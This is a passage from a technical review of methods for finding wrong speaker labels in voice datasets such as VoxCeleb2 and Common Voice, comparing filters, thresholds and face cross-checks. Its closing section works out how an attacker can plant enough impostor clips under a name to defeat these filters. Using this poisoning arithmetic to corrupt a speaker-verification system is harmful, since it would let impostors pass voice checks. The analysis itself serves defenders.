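P is the share of labels that the developer expects to be right, and C is how many times worse it is to keep a mislabelled clip than to lose a good one. Wei and colleagues use this formula with C equal to 1. If P is 98% and C is 1, τ is -3.9, so the developer rejects a clip only if its score is at least 49 times more common among pairs from different speakers than among pairs from the same speaker. If P is still 98% but C is 49, τ is 0, and the developer rejects every clip whose score is more common among pairs from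 different speakers.

P doesn't have to be the same for every source. When an attacker adds 182 false clips to one VoxCeleb2 name, as in the earlier example, only half of the labels under that name are right. If the developer has traced the data and doubts an account, they can set P to 50% for its clips. With C equal to 1, this raises the threshold for those clips from -3.9 to 0.

A developer can also use two thresholds, accepting clips above the upper one, rejecting clips below the lower one and sending the rest to a person. Wei and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. One of their systems, which combined six networks with information about the recordings, had an equal error rate of 1.85% when it decided every pair, and 0.10% on the remaining pairs when it left the least certain 20% undecided. In a dataset of 100,000 clips, reviewing 20% would mean listening to 20,000 clips, so developers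 with plenty of data may prefer to discard the doubtful ones.

This check tests only whether a clip sounds like the person named. A good clone of O'Brien's voice would pass, so detecting it requires other methods.

### How researchers cleaned Common Voice

Researchers can't easily get trusted recordings of the volunteers in Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read aloud in more than 130 languages. Each recording has a client ID, which many researchers use as an identity label, although several people can record under one ID. The page for Mozilla Data Collective's *TidyVoiceX2_ASV Dataset*, a set of recordings from Common Voice, permits speaker verification but forbids anyone to work out who a speaker is.

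In *Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus*, Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues (2025) therefore used the last recording under each ID as the reference. They used ResNet-293 to compare it with every other recording under that ID, leaving out recordings of fewer than three words. This gave 9.2 million scores in 76 languages, with a median of 0.72. The last recording isn't strictly a trusted reference, because if someone other than the main speaker made it, the check would keep that person's recordings and remove the main speaker's.

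To find a threshold, five of the researchers listened to 2,280 pairs without seeing the scores and judged whether each pair came from one speaker. They chose 30 pairs per language, spread evenly over six bands of similarity. They fitted a statistical model to their answers and found that "same" and "different" were equally likely at a score of 0.354. On English celebrity interviews, the equal error rate threshold for the same network is 0.405. When all five judged the same 150 pairs, their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the pairs were in languages they didn't speak.

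Removing every recording that scored below 0.354 would remove 3.5% of recordings in the average language and 1.6% in the median language. The largest loss would be 21.8%, for Taiwanese Southern Min. These percentages don't measure the share of wrong labels, because the listeners judged about half of the pairs near the threshold to be the same person. The middle half of the scores for Taiwanese Southern Min ran from 0.37 to 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for all languages together. Scores this low across the language suggest that the network works poorly on it and that many of the removed recordings were correctly labelled.

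Even so, checking each recording wastes less data than rejecting whole IDs. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier clean-up that discarded 3,387 of 15,180 IDs and considered only those with more than 100 recordings. In their own study, 92% of the 123,737 IDs would lose at most a tenth of their recordings.

*TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to 81 languages to build a public dataset of the same name. The paper excluded files that scored below 0.4, a slightly stricter threshold than the one from the listening test. For volunteers who had recorded in several languages, it removed the whole ID if many pairs of their recordings in different languages scored below 0.2. This removed 433 of 4,907 IDs (about 9%). The finished dataset has about 212,600 speakers who recorded in one language and 4,474 who recorded in several.

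Further training of ResNet-293 on the single-language recordings cut its equal error rate on similar recordings from 2.74% to 0.35%. However, the same filter had cleaned the test recordings, so the test left out many of the cases most likely to cause mistakes. The error rate also fell from 2.97% to 1.60% on a separate set of English conversations, which is better evidence that the dataset is useful. Farhadipour and colleagues report no results for a model trained on the uncleaned recordings, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the cleaning.

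Lin, Šterns and colleagues object that listening tests are subjective and don't scale. *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice*, their abstract for the speaker recognition workshop Odyssey 2026, proposes estimating from the scores how likely each label is to be wrong, then retraining a network so that doubtful recordings count for less. They expect the equal error rate to fall but report no results yet.

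### One speaker with several accounts

Lin and colleagues also point out that earlier cleaning often overlooked people with more than one ID. Comparing a clip with a reference for its own ID can't reveal these duplicates, because the voices match. The developer has to compare different IDs with each other, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 IDs.

In *Towards Speaker Verification for Crowdsourced Speech Collections*, Mendonça, Correia and colleagues (2022) looked for both shared accounts and people with more than one account. Their software sorts all the recordings into groups of similar voices, with as many groups as there are accounts. If one account's recordings fall into two groups, two people have probably shared it. If two accounts' recordings fall into one group, one person probably owns both. They tested this on English and Hebrew speech that paid contributors had recorded on their phones.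 In the Hebrew set, a manual check found more than one speaker in 5 of the 147 accounts. They removed the affected recordings, then mixed up accounts on purpose and counted how many of the mixed-up accounts the software found.

| Accounts mixed up | Shared accounts: precision | Shared accounts: recall | Duplicate accounts: precision | Duplicate accounts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% shared, 5% duplicate | 94% | 73% | 65% | 99% |
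| 10% shared, 5% duplicate | 99% | 52% | 49% | 99% |
| 25% shared, 25% duplicate | 99% | 15% | 91% | 99% |

The software found nearly all duplicate accounts but missed many shared ones. With 25% of each kind, it classed most shared accounts as inconclusive. If shared accounts outnumber duplicates, there are more voices than groups, so the software has to group different people together and then flags their accounts as duplicates. This is why precision for duplicates fell to 49% in the second row.

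The method is useful mainly because people have much less to listen to. Mendonça and colleagues estimate that fully checking the Hebrew set of about 2,100 recordings by hand would take 24,100 comparisons, and that their software would reduce this to about 40 if each problem occurred at a rate of 5%. To check a suspected shared account, a person listens only to its two least similar recordings. For suspected duplicate accounts, they listen to the most similar pair of recordings across the accounts.

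### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if wrong labels are rare. Suppose a developer checks 100,000 clips, of which 2% have wrong labels. The checker misses 5% of the wrong labels and falsely flags 1% of the correct ones. It catches 1,900 of the 2,000 mislabelled clips and wrongly flags 980 of the 98,000 good ones, so its precision is

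$$\frac{1{,}900}{1{,}900+980}\approx 66\%$$

If only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the same checker catches 95 of the 100 mislabelled clips and wrongly flags 999 correctly labelled ones. Its precision falls to about 9%, although its error rates haven't changed. A person who listened to every flagged clip would find about one wrong label in every 11 or 12 clips.

A second check can change these figures considerably. The table assumes that the two checks have the same error rates and make independent mistakes, so the second is no more likely to misjudge a clip that the first misjudged than any other clip.

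| Rule | Caught, of 2,000 wrong | Good clips flagged | Precision | Caught, of 100 wrong | Good clips flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,900 | 980 | 66% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Flag if both checks fail | 1,805 | 10 | 99% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Flag if either check fails | 1,995 | 1,950 | 51% | 100 | 1,988 | 5% |

Flagging a clip only if both checks fail keeps nearly all the good clips but misses about twice as many bad ones. That is a reasonable tradeoff when the bad clips are scattered honest errors, which do little harm. Against an attacker who needs only a few clips to get through, the developer may prefer to flag a clip if either check fails, although this loses about 2% of the good data.

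The errors of two voice networks are rarely independent, though, because the networks are often trained on the same public collections and may both fail on the same noisy clip. If the second network also flags 30% of the good clips that the first flagged by mistake, about 300 of the 999 false alarms remain, and precision in the 0.1% case is 23% instead of 90%. When Wei and colleagues combined the scores of six networks, the equal error rate fell only from 3.60% to 2.15%. A majority vote of six independent networks, each wrong 3.6% of the time, would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Some of the six may have had higher error rates than that, but the gap is large enough to suggest that their errors often overlap.

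A different kind of evidence is more likely to be independent. For example, the developer could check whether another website gives the same name for the recording, or whether the face on the video matches. Heo and colleagues get some extra evidence from the voice scores. A clip of O'Brien should resemble each of the other known people about as much as his reference does. An impostor who scores high only because of a shared microphone will also score high against other people recorded with that microphone. Heo and colleagues lowered the scores of clips whose resemblance to the other people differed from the reference's, which raised the success rate from 81.6% to 85.3% on real meetings and from 87.9% to 91.1% on artificial ones.

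Counting flags by name also helps. If an attacker puts 182 mislabelled clips under one name, the checker in this example flags about 173 of them, compared with about two for a name with 182 correctly labelled clips. The attacked name would stand out, even though most flags across the dataset are false alarms.

### Why honest speakers get low scores

False alarms are more common when something other than the speaker differs between the reference and the clip.

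Short clips contain less speech for the network to use. When Wei and colleagues combined their six networks, the equal error rate was 2.15% overall and 2.62% for pairs in which the shorter recording lasted less than 3 seconds. Adding information about the recordings' lengths and whether their languages matched improved the likelihood ratios for these short pairs but slightly raised their equal error rate, to 2.71%. Using a longer clip is better, and joining several stretches from the same speaker is one way to make one.

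Telephone lines remove part of the sound. *InterBias-SV* (2026) gives equal error rates on Common Voice recordings, averaged over 12 networks. The average was 10.8% for the original recordings, 11.7% after the compression that landlines use (G.711) and 12.7% after an older mobile phone compression (GSM). Error rates varied far more between networks, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points on the original recordings, so the choice of network matters more than the phone line.

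A change of language has a larger effect. It lowers the scores of true matches, as with the radio recordings in the first section, and raises error rates. In *TidyVoice*, the standard ResNet-293 had an equal error rate of 2.74% on pairs in one language and 3.89% when half of the pairs combined two languages. Farhadipour and colleagues found it hardest to tell one person speaking two languages from two people speaking the same language.

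Unfamiliar languages can cause even more errors. One network's equal error rate was 29.5% for Odia, a language of eastern India, and 26.7% for Czech. After further training on *TidyVoice* recordings, the rates fell to 0.9% and 1.6%, although some languages in the test had very few pairs. Error rates also differ between other groups of speakers, so an average can hide a group whose good clips the filter often rejects.

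The developer can also calibrate for whether the recordings' languages match, but only if that information is reliable. In Wei and colleagues' tests, correct information about the match lowered the equal error rate from 2.06% to 1.85%. When software guessed the languages, it was right about whether they matched only 78% of the time, and the equal error rate was 2.07%, no better than without language information.

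Illness and ageing change the voice itself. A cold can block the nose or make a speaker hoarse, and a voice usually changes in pitch and roughness over decades. The measurements above don't show how large these effects are. *InterBias-SV* compares age groups, but differences between younger and older people don't show how one person's score changes over 20 years. For a recording from 1995, the developer should use a reference from about the same time if one exists. If a low score might be due to a cold, checking a second clip from another week is better than setting a stricter threshold.

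*OpenSVBench* (2026), a collection of 9.2 million test pairs, gives separate results for short clips, changes of language, accents, recording devices and distance from the microphone. These results can help a developer choose a checker for a particular dataset, because a network with a low average error rate may still be a poor choice for phone calls if its average comes mostly from studio recordings.

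## Finding wrong labels without a trusted reference

Developers rarely have a trusted recording of every person named in a large dataset. They can still look for wrong labels by comparing the clips under each name with one another. If 181 clips labelled as Conan O'Brien sound alike and one sounds like somebody else, that one is probably mislabelled.

### What these methods assume

The first assumption is that most clips under each name are correct. If the errors are random, a smaller share is enough. Suppose three-quarters of the labels in VoxCeleb2 were wrong at random. A name with 182 clips would have about 46 correct ones and 136 wrong ones, but the wrong ones would come from more than 100 different people, so the named person's voice would still be by far the most common. (An attacker who files many clips of one other voice under a name can break this assumption, as the next section explains.)

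The second assumption is that a network learns consistent labels before it memorises wrong ones. O'Brien's correctly labelled clips all train the network towards the same rule about his voice. A clip of Tarja Halonen under his name contradicts that rule, so the network has to learn it as an exception, which usually takes longer. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) calls this pattern widely recognised, but *Graph Convolutional Network Based Semi-Supervised Learning on Multi-Speaker Meeting Data* (2022) warns that speaker networks memorise wrong labels quickly. Once a network has memorised Halonen's clip as O'Brien's, its predictions no longer show that the label is wrong.

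### Ranking clips by how poorly they fit

In their 2022 experiments on VoxCeleb2, Yuan and colleagues tested two ways of finding the labels they had corrupted. One is the cosine distance between a clip's embedding x and the centroid c of its name:

$$I_d(x)=1-\text{sim}(x,c)$$

The other uses the classifier, the last layer of the network during training, which gives every speaker in the dataset a probability. If the labelled speaker's probability is p_y(x), the score is

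$$I_c(x)=1-p_y(x)$$

If the classifier gives Halonen's misfiled clip a 3% chance of being O'Brien, the clip scores 0.97.

Yuan and colleagues made 20%, 50% or 75% of the labels wrong, ranked all the clips by one of these scores, and flagged the same percentage of clips, starting with the worst. This gave the method the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't know. Precision and recall were about the same because the number of flags roughly equalled the number of wrong labels.

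They also compared four loss functions, the formulas for the error that training reduces. Softmax loss rewards the network only for giving the labelled speaker a high probability. A margin loss also requires the embedding to be closer to the labelled speaker than to any other by a set angle. GE2E has no classifier and compares each clip with the centroids of the speakers in the same batch, the small group of clips the network processes together.

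The last of the four, sub-centre margin loss, gives each speaker several reference points, called sub-centres, and compares a clip only with the nearest one:

$$\cos\theta_y=\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\cos(x,w_{y,k})$$

Here w_{y,k} is sub-centre k of speaker y. Yuan and colleagues tried 3 and 10 sub-centres per speaker. Halonen's clip can settle near one of O'Brien's spare sub-centres while his own clips gather around the main one. If O'Brien had only one centre, Halonen's clip would pull it towards her voice.

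The table gives the precision of both rankings with the softmax and sub-centre losses.

| Added error | Flagging at random | Centroid ranking, softmax | Centroid ranking, sub-centre | Confidence ranking, softmax | Confidence ranking, sub-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, 20% | 20% | 88.1% | 93.7% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Closed-set, 50% | 50% | 76.8% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Closed-set, 75% | 75% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
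| Open-set, 20% | 20% | 39.6% | 94.8% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Open-set, 50% | 50% | 24.5% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Open-set, 75% | 75% | 70.4% | 89.2% | 94.4% | 93.4% |

With up to half the labels wrong, GE2E and the ordinary margin loss gave precision between 90% and 96% on both rankings. With 75% wrong, the confidence ranking had precision of 88% to 94% across all four losses, compared with 70% to 89% for the centroid ranking. Flagging at random would have achieved 75% at that error rate, so a precision of 81% is only six percentage points better than chance.

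The centroid ranking did worse than chance in two of the open-set tests when the network was trained with softmax loss. Yuan and colleagues suspect that wrong labels distort the embeddings so much that cosine distance stops being useful. With 50% open-set error, the same network had an equal error rate of 39.1%, which makes it nearly useless for verification, but ranking by its classifier's confidence still found the wrong labels with 94.6% precision. A developer can therefore start cleaning data with a fairly poor speaker network.

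### When cleaning makes a model worse

Yuan and colleagues then removed the flagged clips and trained a new network with the sub-centre loss. The same network trained on the uncorrupted data had an equal error rate of 7.33%.

| Added error | Equal error rate without cleaning | After centroid ranking | After confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, 20% | 8.56% | 7.56% | 8.16% |
| Closed-set, 50% | 12.91% | 9.48% | 9.48% |
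| Closed-set, 75% | 24.50% | 36.60% | 17.65% |
| Open-set, 20% | 8.55% | 7.64% | 7.80% |
| Open-set, 50% | 13.51% | 8.80% | 9.25% |
| Open-set, 75% | 26.20% | 18.82% | 15.03% |

Cleaning helped in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other, 75% of the clips had wrong labels, and cleaning with the centroid ranking raised the equal error rate from 24.5% to 36.6%. This is probably because the new network had only a quarter of the original data, and more than half of its labels were still wrong. Of every 100 clips, the ranking flagged 75 with 81% precision, so it removed about 61 wrong ones and 14 correct ones, leaving 14 wrong and 11 correct. The confidence ranking left about 9 wrong and 16 correct, and the equal error rate fell to 17.65%. Yuan and colleagues also blame the sub-centre loss, which sometimes fails to settle on a good solution during training.

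Real datasets usually have far fewer wrong labels than this, so the main risk is flagging too many clips. If 2% of the labels in VoxCeleb2 are wrong and the developer guesses 20%, the ranking flags about 218,000 clips, of which at most 22,000 are mislabelled. Yuan and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate by checking a sample by hand. But if a developer checks 500 random clips and finds 10 wrong labels, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

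### Training, rejecting and repeating

A fixed similarity threshold avoids the need to know the error rate. Qin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Attention Module Based Speaker Verification with Iterative Noisy Label Detection*, trained a network on all of VoxCeleb2, removed the clips that scored below a threshold, and trained again on the rest. They compared each clip with a centroid that leaves out every clip from the same video:

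$$c_{s,\setminus v}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\neq v}\sum_{u} f_{s,i,u}$$

In this formula, f is the embedding of clip u from video i under speaker s, v is the video being checked, and N is the number of that speaker's clips from other videos. Leaving out the whole video matters because one video often supplies several clips. If the labelling software mistakes an interviewer for O'Brien throughout a video, the interviewer's clips share a voice and background sound, so they would raise one another's scores if the centroid included them. Qin and colleagues show a VoxCeleb2 video that supplied clips of the right person and clips of someone else under the same speaker number.

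The first round used a threshold of 0.4 and removed 17,697 clips. After retraining, few clips scored below 0.4, but the researchers noticed misfiled ones between 0.4 and 0.5. They raised the threshold to 0.5 and removed 10,646 more. The equal error rate on the original VoxCeleb1 test fell from 0.73% to 0.69% after the first round and to 0.67% after the second. On the harder VoxCeleb1 test, it fell from 1.78% to 1.64% over the two rounds.

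The two rounds removed 28,343 clips, or 2.6% of the dataset. This is a reasonable estimate of how many VoxCeleb2 labels are wrong, but it depends on the thresholds, and some removed clips may have had correct labels and very noisy audio.

### Using a network's earlier predictions

In *Speaker Recognition with Two-Step Multi-Modal Deep Cleansing*, Tao, Lee and colleagues (2022) pointed out a weakness in this procedure. The network that judges the clips has already trained on their labels, which pushed it to associate every mislabelled clip with the wrong speaker.

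Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in 2021, can avoid the problem through cross-validation. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a network on four of them and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth. The developer repeats this with a new network for each part, so no network is used to check labels it trained on. The software then estimates how often examples with one label really belong under another and removes the likely errors, according to *Usage frequency and application variety of research methods* (2026), which used confident learning to clean a dataset for text classification.

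Confident learning suits datasets with a few dozen categories better than datasets with thousands of speakers. A full table of given and true speakers for VoxCeleb2 would have 36 million cells (5,994 × 5,994) and only 1.1 million clips to fill them. The table also has no place for a voice from outside the dataset. Cross-validation is not always the better choice either. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), predictions on the training data itself gave the best results in most tests.

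Another solution is to keep a record of what the network predicted before it memorised the labels. Cross-epoch counting (CEC), a method from 2024, checks each clip in every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Let d_t be 1 if the predicted speaker in epoch t differs from the label, and 0 if they agree. The method keeps two counts, which can be written as

$$R_t=d_t\,(R_{t-1}+1),\qquad S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i$$

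R is the number of consecutive disagreements and returns to zero whenever the prediction matches the label. S is the total number of disagreements so far. Suppose the network's prediction for Halonen's misfiled clip disagrees with the label in epochs 1, 2, 3 and 5 and matches it in epochs 4 and 6. Over the six epochs, R is 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 0, and S ends at 4.

CEC uses the count of consecutive disagreements early in training and the total count later. Early predictions change a lot, so the prediction for a correctly labelled clip may differ from its label once or twice by chance, but a long run of disagreements is more suspicious. Later, the network may have memorised a wrong label, in which case its current prediction will match that label, but the total still includes the earlier disagreements.

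On a dataset with 5% added error, CEC had a recall of 0.995. At that rate, it would miss 25 of the 5,000 wrong labels in a set of 100,000 clips. However, it also flagged correctly labelled clips of people crying, laughing and whispering. A bank's system may need such clips to recognise a customer who is upset or speaking quietly. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026), a review, similarly warns against filters that discard clips with a high training loss, because difficult clips can be among the most informative.

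OR-Gate, the method in *Robust Training for Speaker Verification against Noisy Labels*, is more lenient towards difficult clips. It accepts a label if the named speaker was among the network's top predictions (the top 400 of 5,994 speakers for VoxCeleb2) in at least one earlier epoch. The network trains on all clips for four epochs and then only on accepted ones, but OR-Gate rechecks the rejected clips every epoch.

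Its results are good evidence for the second assumption. When half the labels in VoxCeleb2 were wrong at random, the network had accepted 71% of the correct labels just after those first four epochs, and only about 1 in 10,000 of the accepted labels was wrong. By the 60th epoch it had accepted 96% of the correct labels, but about 1 in 160 of the accepted labels was wrong. The early training on all the data was essential. In the same test on the smaller VoxCeleb1, the equal error rate was 14.4% with no filter, 5.5% with OR-Gate, and 25.8% with OR-Gate but no early training.

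With 5% label error added to VoxCeleb2, OR-Gate's final figures imply that it rejected about 54,300 of the 54,600 wrong labels and about 11,800 labels that the researchers counted as correct, for a recall of 99% and a precision of 82%. The precision is probably an underestimate, because the researchers treated all of VoxCeleb2's original labels as correct. When they added no errors, OR-Gate still rejected 1.1% of the clips, and some of those must have been mislabelled originally.

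### Checking voices against faces and other records

Video gives the developer a second way to identify the speaker. Tao and colleagues used it to help address the problem of checking labels with a network that has already learned them. They first trained a voice network on all of VoxCeleb2 and measured how closely each clip resembled the others under its name. They then set aside the 8% of clips that looked suspicious and trained a new voice network on the rest, so that few if any wrong labels could influence it.

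The second step adds a face network trained on a separate collection of faces. Each clip gets two scores, its average voice similarity and average face similarity to the clean clips under the same name. Tao and colleagues decided which combinations of scores to accept by fitting a boundary to pairs of VoxCeleb1 videos that they knew had the same speaker or different speakers. A clip of O'Brien laughing might have a low voice score but a high face score, so the filter can keep it. Halonen's clip should score low on both.

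This flagged 1.9% of VoxCeleb2, or about 20,700 clips. Tao and colleagues trained four kinds of speaker network with and without those clips. Removing the clips lowered the equal error rate by a relative average of 5.9% on the VoxCeleb1 tests and 3.2% on a set of Chinese recordings. For the strongest network, the rate on the original VoxCeleb1 test fell from 1.02% to 0.93%.

Voice scores are useful for checking the names in VoxCeleb2 because the original labelling didn't use them. The face network is much more accurate, with an equal error rate of 0.03% on pairs of VoxCeleb1 videos, compared with 1.02% for the voice network. But the names in VoxCeleb2 also came from a face network, and two face networks may confuse the same people. *Xing-Audio-NVVASR* (2026), which deals with labels for sounds such as breathing, warns that agreement between a model and a label can hide an error they share.

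Voice scores also catch lip-syncing, which faces can't reveal because the face matches the name and the mouth moves with the sound, but the voice is somebody else's. *VoxBlink* (2023), a collection of YouTube speech, reports finding such cases when the data was inspected by hand. Checking voice similarity, face similarity and whether the sound was speech or music produced a cleaner subset, and a sample of it contained very few wrong labels. The larger *VoxBlink2* (2024), with more than 100,000 speakers, also uses face recognition to decide who is on screen.

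Vu, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *VoxVietnam*, started without any names. They collected YouTube playlists, grouped the clips by voice, then checked each group with faces. For each clip they calculated its average voice distance a and face distance b from the rest of the group, and combined them as a harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. If a clip has a voice distance of 0.2 and a face distance of 1, H is 0.33, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.75. So a clip can pass on a good voice match alone, although Vu and colleagues say they want both to match. Taking the harmonic mean of similarities instead would make the filter reject a clip if either match was poor.

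Even so, the cleaning helped. It removed 58% of the training clips, reducing the set from 384,347 to 161,457, and the equal error rate fell from 14.91% to 13.29% on an easier test and from 24.14% to 21.94% on a harder one. People had checked the labels of all the test pairs by hand, but the test clips had passed the same filter as the training clips, so the gain on unfiltered recordings could differ.

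Developers without video can use other records. *ParsVoice* (2025), a collection of Persian audiobooks, grouped recordings by voice and compared the groups with the narrators' names. Of 325 groups with enough information, 10.8% were linked to more than one narrator. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the share of groups that mix voices, because some books have several narrators. Requiring closer voice matches before merging groups didn't always help. When the threshold rose from 0.90 to 0.95, the main narrator's share of the audio in a typical group fell from 100% to 83%.

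A language model can also make the final decision on whether to change a label, using the competing voice scores, as in the rechecks that *PromptTTSD* describes.

A much simpler check is whether software assigns the same gender to all of a person's clips. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) marks a speaker as doubtful if fewer than 80% of the clips agree, and it marked 4.52% of about 10,200 speakers. Some of those names may contain several people's clips, while others may belong to one person whose voice is hard for the software to classify. The check wouldn't detect a single misfiled clip of Halonen, because at least 37 clips would have to disagree for a name with 182 clips to be marked.

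### Choosing the cut-off automatically and correcting labels

Newer methods try to avoid a hand-picked threshold. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* describes one called DLG-LC, which uses the training loss of each clip. Correctly labelled clips mostly have a low loss and mislabelled clips a high one, so DLG-LC fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and places the threshold between them. The curves are harder to separate when only a few labels are wrong. *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of evidence with how close each example is to others in its category. Their method needs neither a manual threshold nor the error rate. They report recall of at least 98% on a set of photographs with 40% random label error, but they didn't test speech.

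Some methods also correct labels, which saves data when the true speaker is in the dataset. *Graph Convolutional Network Based Semi-Supervised Learning on Multi-Speaker Meeting Data* does this gradually through the loss function:

$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[(1-\alpha_t)\log p_{y_i}+\alpha_t\log p_{\hat{y}_i}\right]$$

B is the number of clips in a batch, y is the given label, ŷ is the speaker that the network ranks as most likely, and p is the probability of each. The weight α_t rises during training, so the network relies mainly on the labels at first and increasingly on its own predictions. A wrong prediction can therefore reinforce itself. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* guards against this with a small set of examples whose labels are known to be right, but a developer who has no trusted recordings would first have to create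 such a set.

*Enhanced label noise robustness through early adaptive filtering* (Fathan, Zhu and Alam, 2024) combines correction and removal in a single training run, so the developer doesn't have to train again from scratch. It also offers a variant with sub-centres, and *Automatic Labeling and Correction of Noisy Labels for Robust Self-Supervised Speaker Verification* (Fathan and Alam, 2025) sets out a version of that variant. The software finds the sub-centre that each speaker's clips use most. It corrects the labels in each batch, then drops any clip whose similarity to its label's most-used sub-centre is below 0.423, up to half of the batch. A dropped clip can return in a later epoch.

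Fathan and Alam tested this on VoxCeleb2 without its original labels. Software grouped the clips by voice and used the groups as labels, and 66.9% of these labels were correct. With a sub-centre loss, the method lowered the equal error rate from 2.94% to 2.41%. In a related test with another loss, correction raised the share of correct labels only to 69.2%, so the improvement probably comes mostly from dropping bad clips.

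### How much random error harms training

Finding wrong labels is worthwhile only if they do real damage, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Pham, Li and Whitehill (*How Does Label Noise Affect the Quality of Speaker Embeddings?*, 2020) trained networks on VoxCeleb2 after shuffling some of the labels. Shuffling 10% or 20% hardly affected the equal error rate, which was 10.9% with the original labels, but shuffling 50% raised it a lot. They concluded that developers should put more effort into collecting large and varied datasets than into labelling them precisely.

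They also tried other kinds of error. Splitting each of 180 speakers across ten labels did no harm. Merging several people under one label had little effect unless most of the training batches contained many merged speakers. When they replaced or overlaid half of every clip with another person's voice, the equal error rate rose by less than five percentage points.

Their interest in the subject came from a collection of YouTube book reviews. A network trained on all 38,707 videos, with each video treated as a different speaker, had an equal error rate of 4.37% on a separate test. Training only on the 8,450 videos known to come from different people gave a rate of 5.65%. In this case the extra data helped more than the wrong labels hurt, but the errors were all cases of one person being given several labels, which is the mildest kind of label error.

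Label errors did more harm in later experiments. The table shows equal error rates on the original VoxCeleb1 test after training with random closed-set label errors, with no attempt to remove them.

| Source | Loss or network | Training data | No added error | 20% error | 50% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Softmax loss | VoxCeleb2 | 9.56% | 13.09% | 25.00% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GE2E loss | VoxCeleb2 | 8.52% | 10.40% | 11.28% |
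| *Robust Training for Speaker Verification against Noisy Labels* | ResNet34 | VoxCeleb1 | 4.36% | 7.99% | 14.39% |
| *Robust Training for Speaker Verification against Noisy Labels* | ResNet34 | VoxCeleb2 | 1.69% | 2.21% | 4.32% |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. Pham and colleagues, who also used GE2E and a network similar in design to Yuan and colleagues', describe an increase of a few percentage points as mild. An increase of half a point is easy to overlook in a network that starts at 10.9% error, but for the ResNet34 trained on VoxCeleb2 with 20% of labels wrong, it means 31% more mistakes.

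The amount of data matters too. With 5% label error, the ResNet34's equal error rate rose from 4.36% to 5.30% on VoxCeleb1 but only from 1.69% to 1.72% on VoxCeleb2, which has about seven times as many clips. An earlier study by Zheng and colleagues found serious harm from 10% to 20% error in recordings from NIST's speaker recognition evaluations. Pham and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because VoxCeleb2 has more recordings of each person, in more varied conditions. Zheng and colleagues also enrolled each speaker with one clip instead of averaging three.

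Batch size may explain the difference at 50% error, where Pham and colleagues saw a large increase with GE2E and Yuan and colleagues saw a much smaller one. Pham and colleagues used 20 clips per batch, while Yuan and colleagues used 128 or 256 and found that larger batches helped. In a large batch, a few wrong clips have less influence on each update to the network.

Experiments by Qin and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues suggest that cleaning a dataset like VoxCeleb2, where perhaps 2% of the labels are wrong by accident, prevents roughly 5% to 10% of a good network's mistakes. This gain is modest, and a developer with a small dataset or a much higher share of wrong labels can expect a larger one. In *VoxVietnam*, the cleaned data gave better results than the full set even though it had less than half as many clips of the same 1,256 people.

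## How deliberate mislabelling defeats checks made for honest error

The cleaning methods in the previous section work if most clips under a name are correct, or at least if the wrong ones don't resemble each other. They also need a network to learn the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones. Honest mistakes usually meet these conditions. But an attacker chooses how many false clips to plant, whose name to put on them and what they have in common, so they can break whichever condition the filter depends on.

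### Outnumbering the real voice

Suppose every genuine clip of Conan O'Brien has the embedding (1, 0) and every clip of an impostor has the embedding (0, 1). The two are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. If the impostor supplies a share q of the clips under O'Brien's name, the centroid is (1 − q, q), and the two voices have these similarities to it:

$$s_{\text{genuine}}=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{(1-q)^2+q^2}},\qquad s_{\text{impostor}}=\frac{q}{\sqrt{(1-q)^2+q^2}}$$

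The second column of the table assumes that O'Brien has 182 genuine clips, the average for VoxCeleb2.

| Impostor's share | False clips added | Score of genuine clips | Score of impostor's clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 121 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 182 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 273 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

When the impostor's clips make up 10% of the total, almost any threshold separates the two voices. At 40%, the impostor's clips pass the threshold of 0.5 that Qin and colleagues used in their second round of cleaning. At 60%, the impostor's clips score higher than O'Brien's, so a filter that discards the lowest-scoring clips discards O'Brien's. A second round makes things worse, because the centroid is then computed entirely from the impostor's voice. The 273 false clips would make up 0.025% of VoxCeleb2.

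The same number of honest errors would have almost no effect on the scores. If the 273 clips came from 273 different people, with vectors all perpendicular to O'Brien's and to each other, his clips would still score above 0.99 and the others below 0.01.

In real recordings, clips of one person vary, so the scores of the two groups spread out and overlap. Two people's embeddings are also rarely exactly perpendicular, and an attacker can look for a similar voice. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,211 celebrities with the 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2's training data. For most of the celebrities, the closest match had a similarity between 0.50 and 0.70. An impostor whose similarity to O'Brien was 0.5 would score 0.58 with only 10% of the clips, enough to pass Qin and colleagues' threshold with 20 false clips.

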